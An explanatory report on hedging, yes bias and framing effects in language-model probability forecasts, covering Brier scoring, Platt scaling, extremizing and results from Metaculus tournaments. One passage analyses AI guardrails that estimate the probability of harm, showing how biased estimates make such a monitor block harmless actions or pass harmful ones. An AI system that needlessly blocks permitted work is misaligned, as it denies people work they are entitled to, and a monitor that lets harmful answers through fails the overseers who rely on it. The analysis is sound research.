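# Systematic biases in language-model probability forecasts: hedging, yes bias and sensitivity to framing

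## Hedging, yes bias and how they are measured

A language model can answer a question about the future with a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass. Researchers who compared such answers with later events have reported several systematic errors. Hedging means stating probabilities closer to 50% than the forecaster's evidence warrants. Yes bias, which psychologists call acquiescence bias in questionnaires, means giving "yes" too high a probability regardless of the question's content. Models may also change their answer when someone rewords the question. These errors matter more now that the forecasts are good. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best systems roughly level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

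*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, reproduces a typical case of hedging. OpenAI's model o3 had to forecast, using information up to 21 July 2024, whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50 metres freestyle world record on 20 August, which he did. The record had stood for 14 years, so o3 calculated a chance of about 0.13% that it would fall in any given week. After adjusting for major meets and a possible mistaken update on Wikipedia, the source that would settle the question, o3 estimated a 98% chance that Cielo would keep the record. It then lowered the estimate to 97% "to hedge" against the remaining unknowns.

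The outcome of this one event cannot show whether 97% was biased, since a forecaster who said 97% and one who said 99.9% would both have expected a yes. There was also some reason for caution, because the Paris Olympics fell within that month. Bias can be detected only across many forecasts. If o3 gave 97% to a thousand events and 995 of them happened, its 97% would be too low.

### Scoring a forecast

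A forecast can be checked once its question resolves, meaning that a stated rule settles it as yes or no. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The 97% forecast on Cielo scored 0.0009, but it would have scored 0.94 if the record had been broken.

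A low score can still mean little. Suppose that 10% of the events in a set happen. That share is the set's base rate, and a forecaster who states 10% every time scores 0.09 without reading a single question. To separate skill from easy questions, statisticians use a split that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability; then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

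Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events given 70% happen 70% of the time. The calibration error is the squared gap between each group's mean forecast and its share of yes outcomes, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is how much higher a forecaster's probabilities are for events that happen than for events that do not. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* measures it in just that way, as the mean forecast on events that happened minus the mean on those that did not. Murphy's version averages the squared gap between each group's share of yes outcomes and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and depends on the questions alone. (Many papers call Murphy's discrimination term "resolution", which has nothing to do with the settling of a question.)

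*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested several models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no news search and no context. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, on questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the score split into 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.216. Removing all of the calibration error, the 0.012 term, would have improved the model's score only to 0.181. In this test, most of the distance from a perfect score came from not knowing which events would happen, which correcting for hedging or yes bias could not have fixed.

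### Slope and shift

Near 0% and 100%, an error of a few percentage points can be a large error in the odds. Going from 98% to 97%, for example, lowers the odds from 49:1 to about 32:1. Forecasting researchers therefore often work in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, −2.2 at 10% and 4.6 at 99%.

On this scale a simple model describes both biases:

stated log odds = slope × warranted log odds + shift.

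The warranted probability is the one that the forecaster's own evidence supports. With a slope of 1 and a shift of 0, the forecaster reports exactly that probability. A slope below 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%, which is hedging, and a slope above 1 is overconfidence. A positive shift raises every forecast, which is yes bias, and a negative shift is a lean towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models respond to different question wordings, found that yes/no wording mostly moved them towards "no", so a negative shift can't be ruled out in advance.

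With a slope of 0.6 and a shift of 0.3, an event that warrants 10% gets a forecast of 27%. The log odds of 10% are −2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.32, and adding 0.3 gives −1.02, which corresponds to 27%.

| Warranted | Stated, slope 0.6 only | Stated, shift 0.3 only | Stated, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1.3% | 8% |
| 10% | 21% | 13% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| 90% | 79% | 92% | 83% |
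| 99% | 94% | 99.3% | 96% |

Hedging and yes bias both raise a forecast when the warranted probability is below 50%. Above 50%, hedging lowers the forecast while yes bias raises it, and at 68% the two cancel exactly. A researcher who looked only at fairly confident "yes" forecasts could miss both errors.

The table also shows why some experiments use complement pairs, in which the model is asked a question and its exact opposite separately. If an event warrants 10%, its opposite warrants 90%. A forecaster with the slope alone states 21% and 79%, which sum to 100%. Adding the shift makes them 27% and 83%, which sum to 110%. The sum can therefore reveal a shift but not hedging alone.

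A straight line is a simplification. Alur and colleagues report that models often go no higher than 95% on events that are certain. A fixed ceiling like this would bend the line at its end, so a single slope would describe it badly.

### Platt scaling as the inverse

Anyone who knew the slope and the shift could recover the warranted probability by solving the equation backwards:

warranted log odds = (1/slope) × stated log odds − shift/slope.

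In the worked example, this means multiplying the stated log odds by 1.67 and subtracting 0.5, which turns the stated 83% back into 90%. This kind of correction is called Platt scaling, after John Platt, who introduced it for the output of a type of machine-learning classifier. The multiplier is the correction slope, and the constant added is the correction shift. A hedger, whose reporting slope is below 1, needs a correction slope above 1. If there is also no shift, the correction is called extremizing, and the theory of combined forecasts gives further reasons to use it. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, write the same correction without logarithms, as δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ), where γ is the correction slope and the logarithm of δ is the correction shift.

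A correction map runs the other way, from stated to true probability, so its slope and constant have the opposite meanings, which causes confusion between papers. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people judging whether cells were "blast" cells, uses a map of this kind. A slope below 1 means that the judgments were too extreme, and a positive constant means that people gave "blast" too low a probability. Correcting a yes bias therefore requires a negative shift.

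Nobody observes warranted probabilities, so researchers estimate the correction from outcomes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a language-model forecasting system, chooses the two numbers that minimise log loss, a penalty that grows steeply for confident errors. It tests the result by leaving out one forecast at a time. But other forecasts on the same question can stay in the fitting data, so the paper warns that its estimates may be optimistic.

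Alur and colleagues instead fix the correction slope in advance at √3, about 1.73, to avoid overfitting it to their benchmark. That value would fully correct a reporting slope of about 0.58, close to the one in the table. But it is too small to correct their own example of hedging, in which a model states a true probability of 85% as 60%. A correction slope of √3 raises 60% only to 67%.

A correction slope also depends on both the forecaster and the set of questions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the same equation to prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens and its price serves as a probability. On Kalshi, political contracts a week before resolution needed a correction slope of 1.83, enough to turn a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%. Weather contracts in their last two days needed slopes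 between 0.69 and 0.97, since their prices were too extreme. Pooling the two would give an average slope that is wrong for both. Random error also lowers the slope, because forecasts that scatter widely around the warranted value need to be made less extreme. A forecaster who hedges and also makes large random errors can therefore have a correction slope near 1 and look unbiased.

### Ignorance that looks like hedging

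A forecast near 50% may accurately reflect a lack of knowledge, which makes hedging hard to identify. For their other example of hedging, Alur and colleagues asked o3 whether an index of US corporate bonds would show a positive return over the month from 21 July 2024. The model found that about 61% of past months had been positive, weighed the bonds' interest income against the risk of rising yields, and lowered its initial forecast from 62% to 60%. The index rose, but one rise is weak evidence against a forecast of 60%, which is about what a careful person with no special insight into the bond market ought to say. We could call the answer hedged only if we knew that events to which o3 gives 60% happen clearly more often than that.

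If they do happen 60% of the time, stretching the forecast to 67% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.240 to 0.245.

Good calibration doesn't prove knowledge either. Guthrie and Franck note that home teams won 53% of games in the 2020–21 season of North America's National Hockey League. A forecaster who stated 53% before every game would have been well calibrated but useless to anyone choosing between teams. Clustered forecasts can therefore reflect either hedging or honest ignorance, and only the outcomes within each cluster can distinguish the two.

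Li and colleagues' results should be read with the same caution. The average correlation between the errors of the four Claude models in their study rose from 0.53 on events before the training cutoff to 0.75 on events after it. They attribute this rise to a shared strategy of hedging towards the base rate. But Opus's discrimination fell from 0.048 on the earlier questions to 0.034 on the later ones, and its calibration error also fell, from 0.023 to 0.012. A forecaster who knew less and was appropriately less confident would produce that pattern. Hedging in the strict sense should have increased the calibration error.

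### Question sets that look like yes bias

The most direct evidence for yes bias, a mean forecast above the share of yes outcomes, is open to a similar doubt. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models 31 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean forecast was 57.35%, but only 14 questions, or 45%, resolved yes. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest acquiescence as the explanation, but with only 31 questions, the gap could plausibly be due to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with a mean of 57% would expect about 18 yes outcomes, with a standard deviation of between two and three, so 14 would not be very surprising. The study collected over a thousand individual forecasts, but this does not make chance a less likely explanation, because they all concern the same 31 events.

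Larger samples remove the effect of luck but not the effect of which questions are asked. People tend to ask about events that would be news, and many of those never happen. In Le's data, 38.1% of resolved Kalshi contracts and 40.4% of those on Polymarket in the three topics compared resolved yes. For Kalshi's weather contracts, the share was 24.0%. A forecaster who knew nothing about the weather contracts and gave each one 50% would have a mean forecast 26 points above the share of yes outcomes, without any bias toward yes. Hedging can also produce an excess. If every event in a set warrants 10%, the slope of 0.6 alone raises the mean forecast to 21%.

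Reversing the questions helps distinguish these explanations. If every weather contract is reworded as its opposite, 76% of them resolve yes. The forecaster who says 50% is then 26 points too low, and the hedger is also below the share of yes outcomes. A forecaster with a pure yes bias, who says 57% where the evidence warrants 50%, says 57% for both versions. Without such pairs, a fitted shift reflects both the forecaster's habits and the base rates of the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* partly accounts for this on ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on nine sources of questions, by fitting one common slope and shift plus a separate adjustment to the shift for each source. If the shift varied greatly between sources, a general yes bias would not explain it well.

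### Questions that never resolve

All of these measurements need outcomes, but some of the questions that people most want answered are unresolvable. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) discuss two kinds in *Reciprocal Scoring*. One is the causal effect of a policy, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would have prevented. Nobody can observe this effect, because the mandate is either imposed or not. Comparing a forecast of deaths "if there is a mandate" with one "if there is not" does not solve the problem, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high. The other kind resolves too late for anyone now making or using the forecast, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

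Platt scaling can't be fitted without outcomes. Researchers can only measure slope and shift on checkable questions and ask whether the same biases carry over, which depends on what else they can infer without resolutions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats the general version of this problem as the field's main open task. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how that success declines on other kinds, such as forecasts conditional on some event.

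The two biases can also have opposite practical effects, depending on how someone uses the forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and can block the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. Nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. If the threshold is 5% and the estimates follow the slope and shift of the worked example, an action that warrants a 1% estimate gets 8% instead, and the guardrail blocks it needlessly.

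In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a version that compares two estimates. It withholds an answer when the log odds of harm from giving it exceed the log odds of harm from abstaining by more than a set threshold. They intend their training method to yield calibrated and cautious predictions, but with a predictor that had the same slope and shift, this version would fail in the other direction, by withholding too few answers. The shift cancels in the subtraction because it appears in both estimates, but the slope shrinks a warranted difference of 1 to 0.6. A threshold of 1 would therefore let through every answer with a warranted difference of up to 1.67.

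## Why forecasts might sit too close to 50%, in theory

Researchers who combine human forecasts were moving them away from 50% before language models made any forecasts. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why an average of many people's forecasts needs this. One reason is that forecasters hold different evidence, and the other is random error near the ends of the scale. Neither requires anyone to hedge, so an average can need a correction slope above 1 even if every forecaster reported exactly what their own evidence warranted.

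### Evidence that forecasters do not share

Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each learns something that raises their estimate to 70%. Suppose also that their evidence is independent, in the sense that once we know whether the event happens, we can't learn anything about one forecaster's evidence from the other's. Each piece of evidence moves the odds from 1:1 to 7:3. Together they move the odds to 49:9, a probability of about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. In log odds, the average is 0.85 and the right answer is twice that, 1.69, so the correction slope is 2.

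Both forecasters were right to say 70%, because each had to allow for evidence they had not seen. Together they have seen more evidence than either has alone, and averaging their forecasts does not account for this. As Baron and colleagues point out, taking the median or averaging the log odds does not help, since both also give 70% here.

If the two forecasters had instead read the same article, 70% would be the right answer. Moving it to 84% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231.

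The starting point matters too. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the assumptions under which common ways of combining probabilities are exact. For two forecasters with independent evidence and a shared starting probability π, the formula is

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π)/π.

Both forecasts already include the starting odds, so the last factor removes the duplicate. If the base rate is 10% and both forecasters reach 20%, the combined odds are 9:16, or 36%. Doubling the average log odds would give 6%, wrongly putting the forecast below the base rate when both forecasters had found reasons to go above it.

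Independent evidence and hedging can also require the same correction. The table gives the right slope for the average log odds of two forecasters who start from 50%. Tammet and colleagues derive three of the entries. The fourth, for hedgers with the same evidence, follows by the same arithmetic.

| | Same evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each states the full log odds | 1 | 2 |
| Each states half the log odds | 2 | 4 |

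A fitted slope of 2 could therefore come from two honest forecasters with separate evidence or from two forecasters who hedge and have the same evidence. A slope of 1 is also ambiguous, because it could come from two forecasters with independent evidence who each overstate their log odds by a factor of two.

Real forecasters usually share some of their evidence. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that each saw one shared observation and one private observation. The best slope was 1.2, but it still left some avoidable error because the right adjustment depended on what the sources had seen in each case.

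Ten runs of one language model, given the same question and the same articles, differ only through the random sampling of words. They share the same evidence, so the information argument doesn't justify stretching their average away from 50%. Treating ten answers of 60% as independent would give a combined forecast of 98%. Runs that search the news separately, like the agents in the system Alur and colleagues built, may find different articles, which makes some stretching reasonable. But they still share everything the model learned in training.

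Runs may also differ because they answer different readings of an ambiguous question. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true on one reading and 80% on another, and the readings are equally likely, the right answer is the plain average, 55%. When Tammet and colleagues simulated such cases, multiplying the odds scored worse than forecasting 50% every time.

With a single run there is nothing to pool. If single forecasts turn out to need stretching, unshared evidence cannot be the explanation.

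### Random error near the ends of the scale

A forecaster cannot go above 100%, so any error on an event that is certain to happen must be downwards. Errors can also lower the average forecast for an event that is only likely. If an event warrants 98%, and three runs of a model give log odds that are too low by 1.5, exactly right and too high by 1.5, the forecasts are 91.6%, 98% and 99.5%. The errors balance in log odds, but in percentage points the low forecast misses by much more than the high one, so the average is 96.4%. With errors of the same size, the average is 65% for an event that warrants 70%, and the errors cancel only for an event that warrants 50%.

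The median of the three runs is still 98%, and averaging their log odds also gives 98%. Baron and colleagues note that random error of this kind does not shift the median or, "arguably", the mean of the log odds. They suggest using the median to tell their two explanations apart. If the median of many forecasts needs as much stretching away from 50% as the mean does, random error is not the main cause.

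Random error has the opposite effect on single forecasts. The more they scatter, the lower the correction slope they need. Averaging many runs removes most of the scatter but keeps the pull toward 50%. The same model could therefore need a slope below 1 for its single forecasts and above 1 for the average of a hundred.

### Extremizing as Platt scaling

The usual way to extremize a group of n forecasts is to average their log odds and multiply by a factor d:

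combined log odds = d × (log odds₁ + … + log oddsₙ)/n.

An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, which is the nth root of a product. If G is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, the formula becomes

combined log odds = d × log G + 0.

This is Platt scaling with a slope of d and no shift, applied to the probability whose odds are G. Alur and colleagues prove the equivalence in an appendix. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90% have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 9. The geometric mean of these odds is 3.16, or a probability of 76%, and a slope of d = √3 raises this to 88%. The ordinary average of the three forecasts is 73%, which the same slope raises to 85%.

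Alur and colleagues use the Platt form because it needs only one number as input. In their system, a supervising model looks for disagreements between the runs, searches for further information and may then revise the average. The formula for a group of forecasts takes the original runs as input, so using it would discard the revision.

Extremizing multiplies the log odds without adding a shift, so it cannot remove a yes bias and can make one worse. Suppose a model with a shift of 0.3 in log odds forecasts 57% where the evidence warrants 50%. Multiplying the log odds by √3 also multiplies the error, which raises the forecast to 63%.

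The factor d can be estimated from data. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a formula with one adjustable parameter from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. The formula beat several widely used methods when tested on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post reviewing this literature, they put the best factor between 1.161 and 3.921, a wide range that would turn 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. The post adds that the real forecasts did not follow the distribution that the model assumed, although the formula still did well.

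### Where √3 comes from

Alur and colleagues took their fixed slope of √3 from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), a theoretical paper on how to combine experts' estimates without knowing the evidence behind them.

Combining forecasts requires some assumption about how the forecasters' evidence is related. Suppose two experts each see the toss of a different fair coin, and an event happens only if the two coins land differently. Each expert honestly says 50%, yet together they know the answer. No formula could recover it from two forecasts of 50%. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) show in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that if the two experts' evidence may be related in any way, the rule with the smallest worst-case error is to ignore both forecasts and always say 50%. Its expected squared error can then exceed that of a fully informed forecaster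 by as much as 0.25. When the evidence is independent given the outcome, a log-odds formula they propose keeps the excess below 0.0226.

Neyman and Roughgarden exclude cases like the two coins with a condition they call projective substitutes. Roughly, it requires evidence to have diminishing returns. More exactly, if two groups of experts both learn one more expert's evidence, neither group should become worse at predicting the other's estimate. They also assume that whoever combines the estimates knows the prior, meaning the expected value before anyone saw evidence. The combined estimate is then

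prior + d × (average − prior).

They judge a value of d by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that the combined estimate achieves in the worst case. The possible improvement is what someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve. For two experts, the best factor is about 1.29, which guarantees 76% of the possible improvement, compared with 71% for the plain average. No other method can guarantee more than 76%. As the number of experts grows, the factor in their theorem rises towards √3, about 1.73. This factor is a compromise, since a much larger one can be best when the experts' evidence is independent, and no adjustment is needed when their evidence is identical.

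In one of their examples, a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two experts each see one toss. If both tosses land heads, each expert estimates the chance at 2/3, but someone who saw both tosses would say 3/4. Multiplying the average estimate's distance from the prior of 1/2 by 1.5 gives 3/4. Someone who didn't know how the experts' evidence was related would have to use the more cautious factor of 1.29.

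The theorem's assumptions differ in several ways from the setting in which Alur and colleagues apply it. Most importantly, the experts in the theorem do not hedge. Each reports exactly what their evidence warrants, and the factor compensates for evidence they have not shared. The derivation does not estimate how far a language model understates its confidence. The factor of √3 (about 1.73) is also a limit for a large number of experts. Alur and colleagues use ten runs per question, so even if each run counted as a separate expert, the formula would give 1.62.

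Neyman and Roughgarden also work on a different scale. They stretch estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and they say that methods for probabilities are outside their setting. Their formula can give impossible values when applied directly to probabilities. With a prior of 50%, for example, it would turn an average of 85% into 111%. Working in log odds avoids this, but the theorem doesn't cover log odds.

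Neyman and Roughgarden move the average forecast away from the prior, while Alur and colleagues move forecasts away from 50%. Like Neyman and Roughgarden, Satopää and Ungar (2015) recommend moving averages of real-valued forecasts away from the overall mean. If the prior is 10% and the average forecast is 20%, Neyman and Roughgarden's formula raises the forecast to 27%, while multiplying its log odds by √3 lowers it to 8%.

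Questions with more than two possible answers have the same problem. Another forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, gives an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to slightly less than 100%. Multiplying the averaged log odds by √3 would lower each probability to 22% and the total to 66%.

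The theorem therefore does not justify using √3 to correct a single model's hedging, although this correction did lower the Brier score of Alur and colleagues' system on ForecastBench.

### Possible causes in language models

Alur and colleagues suggest that hedging in language models likely comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they do not test this. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more common. If raters dislike confident answers that turn out wrong more than they dislike vague ones, the model would learn to be cautious. The same model should then have a slope closer to 1 before RLHF than after it. The hedging should appear in single runs and affect likely and unlikely events alike. Complement pairs should still sum to 100%, because this kind of caution lowers the slope without adding a shift.

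The reasons models give for their forecasts fit this account. Alur and colleagues paraphrase a typical one as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe." But a model may write such a sentence because its training data contains many like it, and we can't tell from the sentence which stage of training made the forecast cautious.

A rival explanation is that models hedge because they imitate human writing. Language models first learn to predict text, much of it by people who seldom write "99.7%" and often qualify their claims. If this explanation is right, models should hedge even before RLHF begins. The hedging should also be similar in models from different companies, which learn from much of the same text, and stronger on subjects where human writers are more guarded.

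A habit of using round numbers would produce a different pattern, with forecasts clustered at a few values, a bend at each end of the calibration curve and little error in between. In the middle of the scale, rounding to the nearest 5% moves about as many forecasts towards 50% as away from it. Near the top, a model that also avoids 100% will say 95% for anything higher, which shrinks odds of 332:1 (99.7%) to 19:1. The same happens in reverse near 0%. Asking for odds such as "1 in 400" instead of a percentage should reduce the effect.

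People tend to ask about newsworthy events, which could also mislead the model in a way that looks like a yes bias. A model may take a question about a dramatic possibility, such as the collapse of a government, as a sign that the event is likely. It would then overestimate the probability of that event, however the question is worded. If the collapse warrants 5%, the model might say 15% when asked whether the government will fall and 85% when asked whether it will survive. These answers sum to 100%, whereas a true yes bias would push the sum above 100%.

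Hedging would produce the same two answers, so telling it apart from a newsworthiness effect requires questions about dramatic events that are likely. If a collapse warrants a forecast of 90%, hedging lowers the forecast, while an exaggerated sense of newsworthiness raises it. The newsworthiness effect should also disappear on questions that a program generates from a table of data, such as whether a city's temperature will exceed a given value.

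### Probabilities of descriptions

All of these explanations treat a probability as belonging to an event. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people's judgments attach to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their theory a person weighs the support for a hypothesis A, written s(A), against the support for its alternative B:

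judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support is how strong the evidence for a description seems. The theory's central assumption is that a description gets at least as much support when it lists its possibilities ("unpacks" them) as when it lumps them together, because people overlook unmentioned possibilities.

Suppose Anna is one of four equally strong candidates in an election, each with a support of 3. Suppose also that her three rivals have a combined support of 9 when they are named, but only 4.5 when they are described as "someone else", because that phrase brings only part of their support to mind. A person would then give Anna a 40% chance of winning (3/7.5) and someone else a 60% chance. These two answers are coherent because they sum to 100%, but Anna's chance should be 25%. The person would give that answer (3/12) if the question named her three rivals. If the person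 answered a separate question about each candidate, with the others always described as "someone else", the four answers would sum to 160%.

Tversky and Koehler report experimental support for the theory's main predictions. Unpacking a hypothesis raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it. People's judgments of two complementary hypotheses summed to 100%, but when a hypothesis was split into parts, their judgments of the parts summed to more than their judgment of the whole. The excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

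If language models judge in the same way, their complement pairs should sum to about 100%, and a sum well above that would point to a yes bias. Totals across more than two outcomes are harder to interpret because several biases inflate them. A hedger with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example would give each of the four candidates 34%, for a total of 136%. A yes bias with a shift of 0.3 would give each 31%, for a total of 124%. Only support theory predicts that the forecast for Anna will fall when the question lists three names instead of "someone else", since neither a fixed slope nor a fixed shift depends on how fully the question describes the alternative.

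## Live tournaments: forecasts made before the answer was known

The cleanest test for hedging and yes bias uses events that have not happened yet, because their outcomes cannot appear in the model's training data or in a news search. Leaked answers can distort the measurement of hedging in particular. A model that has partly memorized an event may give it 80%. If all such events happened, the model will appear to hedge, even though the 80% came from incomplete recall of the answer.

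When a model is tested on past questions, it may already know the answers. In *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger dynomight tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold, all resolved after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. The forecasts were overconfident, the opposite of hedged. Events that GPT-4 gave about a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60–75% of the time. But dynomight could not verify that GPT-4 knew nothing of later events. The set also contained entries such as "test question", which no forecaster could know anything about.

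Live tests prevent answers from leaking to the model, but they are small because someone has to write each question and wait for its outcome. A Brier score of 0.20, typical of the early studies, means that forecasts miss the outcome by about 45 percentage points (the square root of 0.20). The average error over n questions then has a standard error of about 45/√n points. A yes bias of 5 points would therefore be two standard errors from zero only with more than 300 questions, and the first two studies had 23 and 31.

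### GPT-4 against a human crowd

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 participants. They used the tournament's 23 yes/no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon. GPT-4 could not search for news. It received each question with its background text and resolution rules, and in some cases the crowd's median forecast. It answered each question once, and Schoenegger and Park compared the answer with the crowd's median at the end of the same day.

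GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. GPT-4's score was not significantly different from the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50% (p = 0.23). With only 23 questions, the 95% interval for its score runs from about 0.12 to 0.28, which is consistent with forecasts much better than always saying 50% or slightly worse. GPT-4's forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 16 of the 23 questions, and the crowd's was for 22.

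Schoenegger and Park suspected that RLHF had pulled GPT-4's forecasts towards 50%. The forecasts had a smaller spread around 50% than the crowd's (about 21 points compared with 29), but the difference was not significant in a standard test for unequal spreads (p = 0.47). Even a significant difference would not have proved hedging, because GPT-4 knew less than the crowd and so had reason to stay closer to 50%.

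The published figures allow a more direct check for hedging. A calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.25 minus the mean squared distance of its forecasts from 50%. For GPT-4 this is 0.25 − 0.21², or about 0.206, almost exactly its actual score. A forecaster that hedges scores better than its forecasts imply, because the outcomes it thinks likely happen more often than it says. If GPT-4 had hedged with the reporting slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, it would have scored roughly 0.16. On this evidence its confidence matched its knowledge, but luck alone can move the score on 23 questions by about 0.04, so it may still have hedged moderately. The crowd looks more underconfident than GPT-4, because its forecasts implied a score of about 0.17 and it scored 0.07.

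A commenter on dynomight's post noticed another pattern in the same 23 forecasts, a hump at 60%. The next study had enough forecasts to examine it.

### The silicon crowd

Schoenegger and colleagues tested 12 models on questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The models ranged from GPT-4 to small models with 7 billion parameters, and three could search the internet. They asked each model all 31 questions three times, within 48 hours of each question's opening where possible. Technical failures, refusals and a change of model behind one of the services reduced the number of forecasts from a possible 1,116 to 1,007.

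The median of all the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, significantly better than always forecasting 50%. The human crowd's median scored 0.19. The difference was not significant, though the study could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08.

The claim of yes bias is based on the gap between the mean forecast of 57.35% and the 45% of questions that resolved yes. The paper reports that the mean is significantly above 50%, with a t statistic (the distance from 50% in standard errors) of 86.20. This number appears in both the preprint and the version published in *Science Advances*, but it cannot be right. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 20.93 points, so the mean of 1,007 forecasts has a standard error of 0.66 points, and 57.35 is 11.1 standard errors above 50. Measuring the distance from 0.5 instead of 50 gives the printed value, as if someone had entered 50%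 as 0.5 on a scale that runs to 100.

Even 11.1 greatly overstates the evidence for bias, because the calculation uses the number of forecasts instead of the number of events and compares the mean forecast with 50% instead of with the share of events that happened. That share was 45% across 31 questions, with a standard error of about 9 points, so the gap of 12 points is 1.4 standard errors. It is 1.6 standard errors when calculated from the errors of the models' median forecasts, which tended to be higher for events that happened. Chance would produce a gap at least this large in more than one study in ten.

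The result therefore suggests a yes bias but does not establish one. It counts against hedging as the explanation, because a pull towards 50% could not move an average from 45% past 50% to 57%. Schoenegger and colleagues call the models overconfident, by which they mean that events happened less often than forecast. In this report's terms, that is a positive shift rather than a slope above 1.

### Round numbers and missing extremes

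The preprint's appendix counts the forecasts at every whole percentage.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0–1% | 23 |
| 2–9% | 3 |
| 10–49% | 252 |
| 50% | 38 |
| 51–90% | 653 |
| 91–98% | 15 |
| 99–100% | 23 |

Of the 1,007 forecasts, 871 are multiples of 5. The models gave 50% in 38 forecasts and never gave 49% or 51%. Three values, 60%, 65% and 70%, make up 40% of the forecasts.

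Rounding to the nearest 5% does little harm by itself. It adds an average of 0.0002 to the expected Brier score, a thousandth of what the models scored. It also doesn't explain why the models chose 60% in 149 cases but 40% in only 58, because a preference for round numbers would favor both equally.

The sparse rows near the ends of the table look more like hedging. The models sometimes gave 1% or 99%, though a few of these were "no" or "yes" answers that the researchers converted to numbers. But they almost never used the range from 2% to 9%, where many forecasts of unlikely events belong. The pooled forecast, which is the median of the 12 models, never went below 20% or above 80%, as inferred from the scores that Schoenegger and colleagues list for each question.

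On four questions the human crowd was within 7 points of the correct answer, and the models' median missed by between 20 and 60 points. The largest miss was on whether NASA would restore communications with the Voyager 1 probe before 2024. The models' median was 60%, and NASA did not. The models' median of 70% beat the crowd, which missed by 88 points, on whether the US Supreme Court would decide by the end of 2023 about hearing a case on presidential immunity. A habit of answering 60% or 70% would produce both results, whereas a forecaster who hedged but understood the Voyager question would have stayed below 50%.

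A second experiment also points to missing information. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 made forecasts, saw the median human forecast and revised their own. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging the model's forecast with the human median did better than either model's own revision. The human median could also have offset a yes bias, so this experiment does not separate that bias from missing information.

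### Bots against professionals in 2024

Starting in 2024, Metaculus ran tournaments for bots, programs that search for news, query one or more language models and submit a forecast. Ten professional forecasters answered some of the same questions in private so that the bots could not copy them. Metaculus calls these forecasters Pros and selects them for their records.

Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. For each yes/no question, it divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. An average score of −10 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 10% less probability than the Pros did.

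In the third quarter of 2024, 55 bots entered, and Metaculus compared the median forecast of nine of the best bots with the Pros' median on 113 questions. The bots' median scored −11.3 against the Pros. The bots made far fewer forecasts below 20% than the Pros, who went below 2% and above 90%. Events that the bots gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time.

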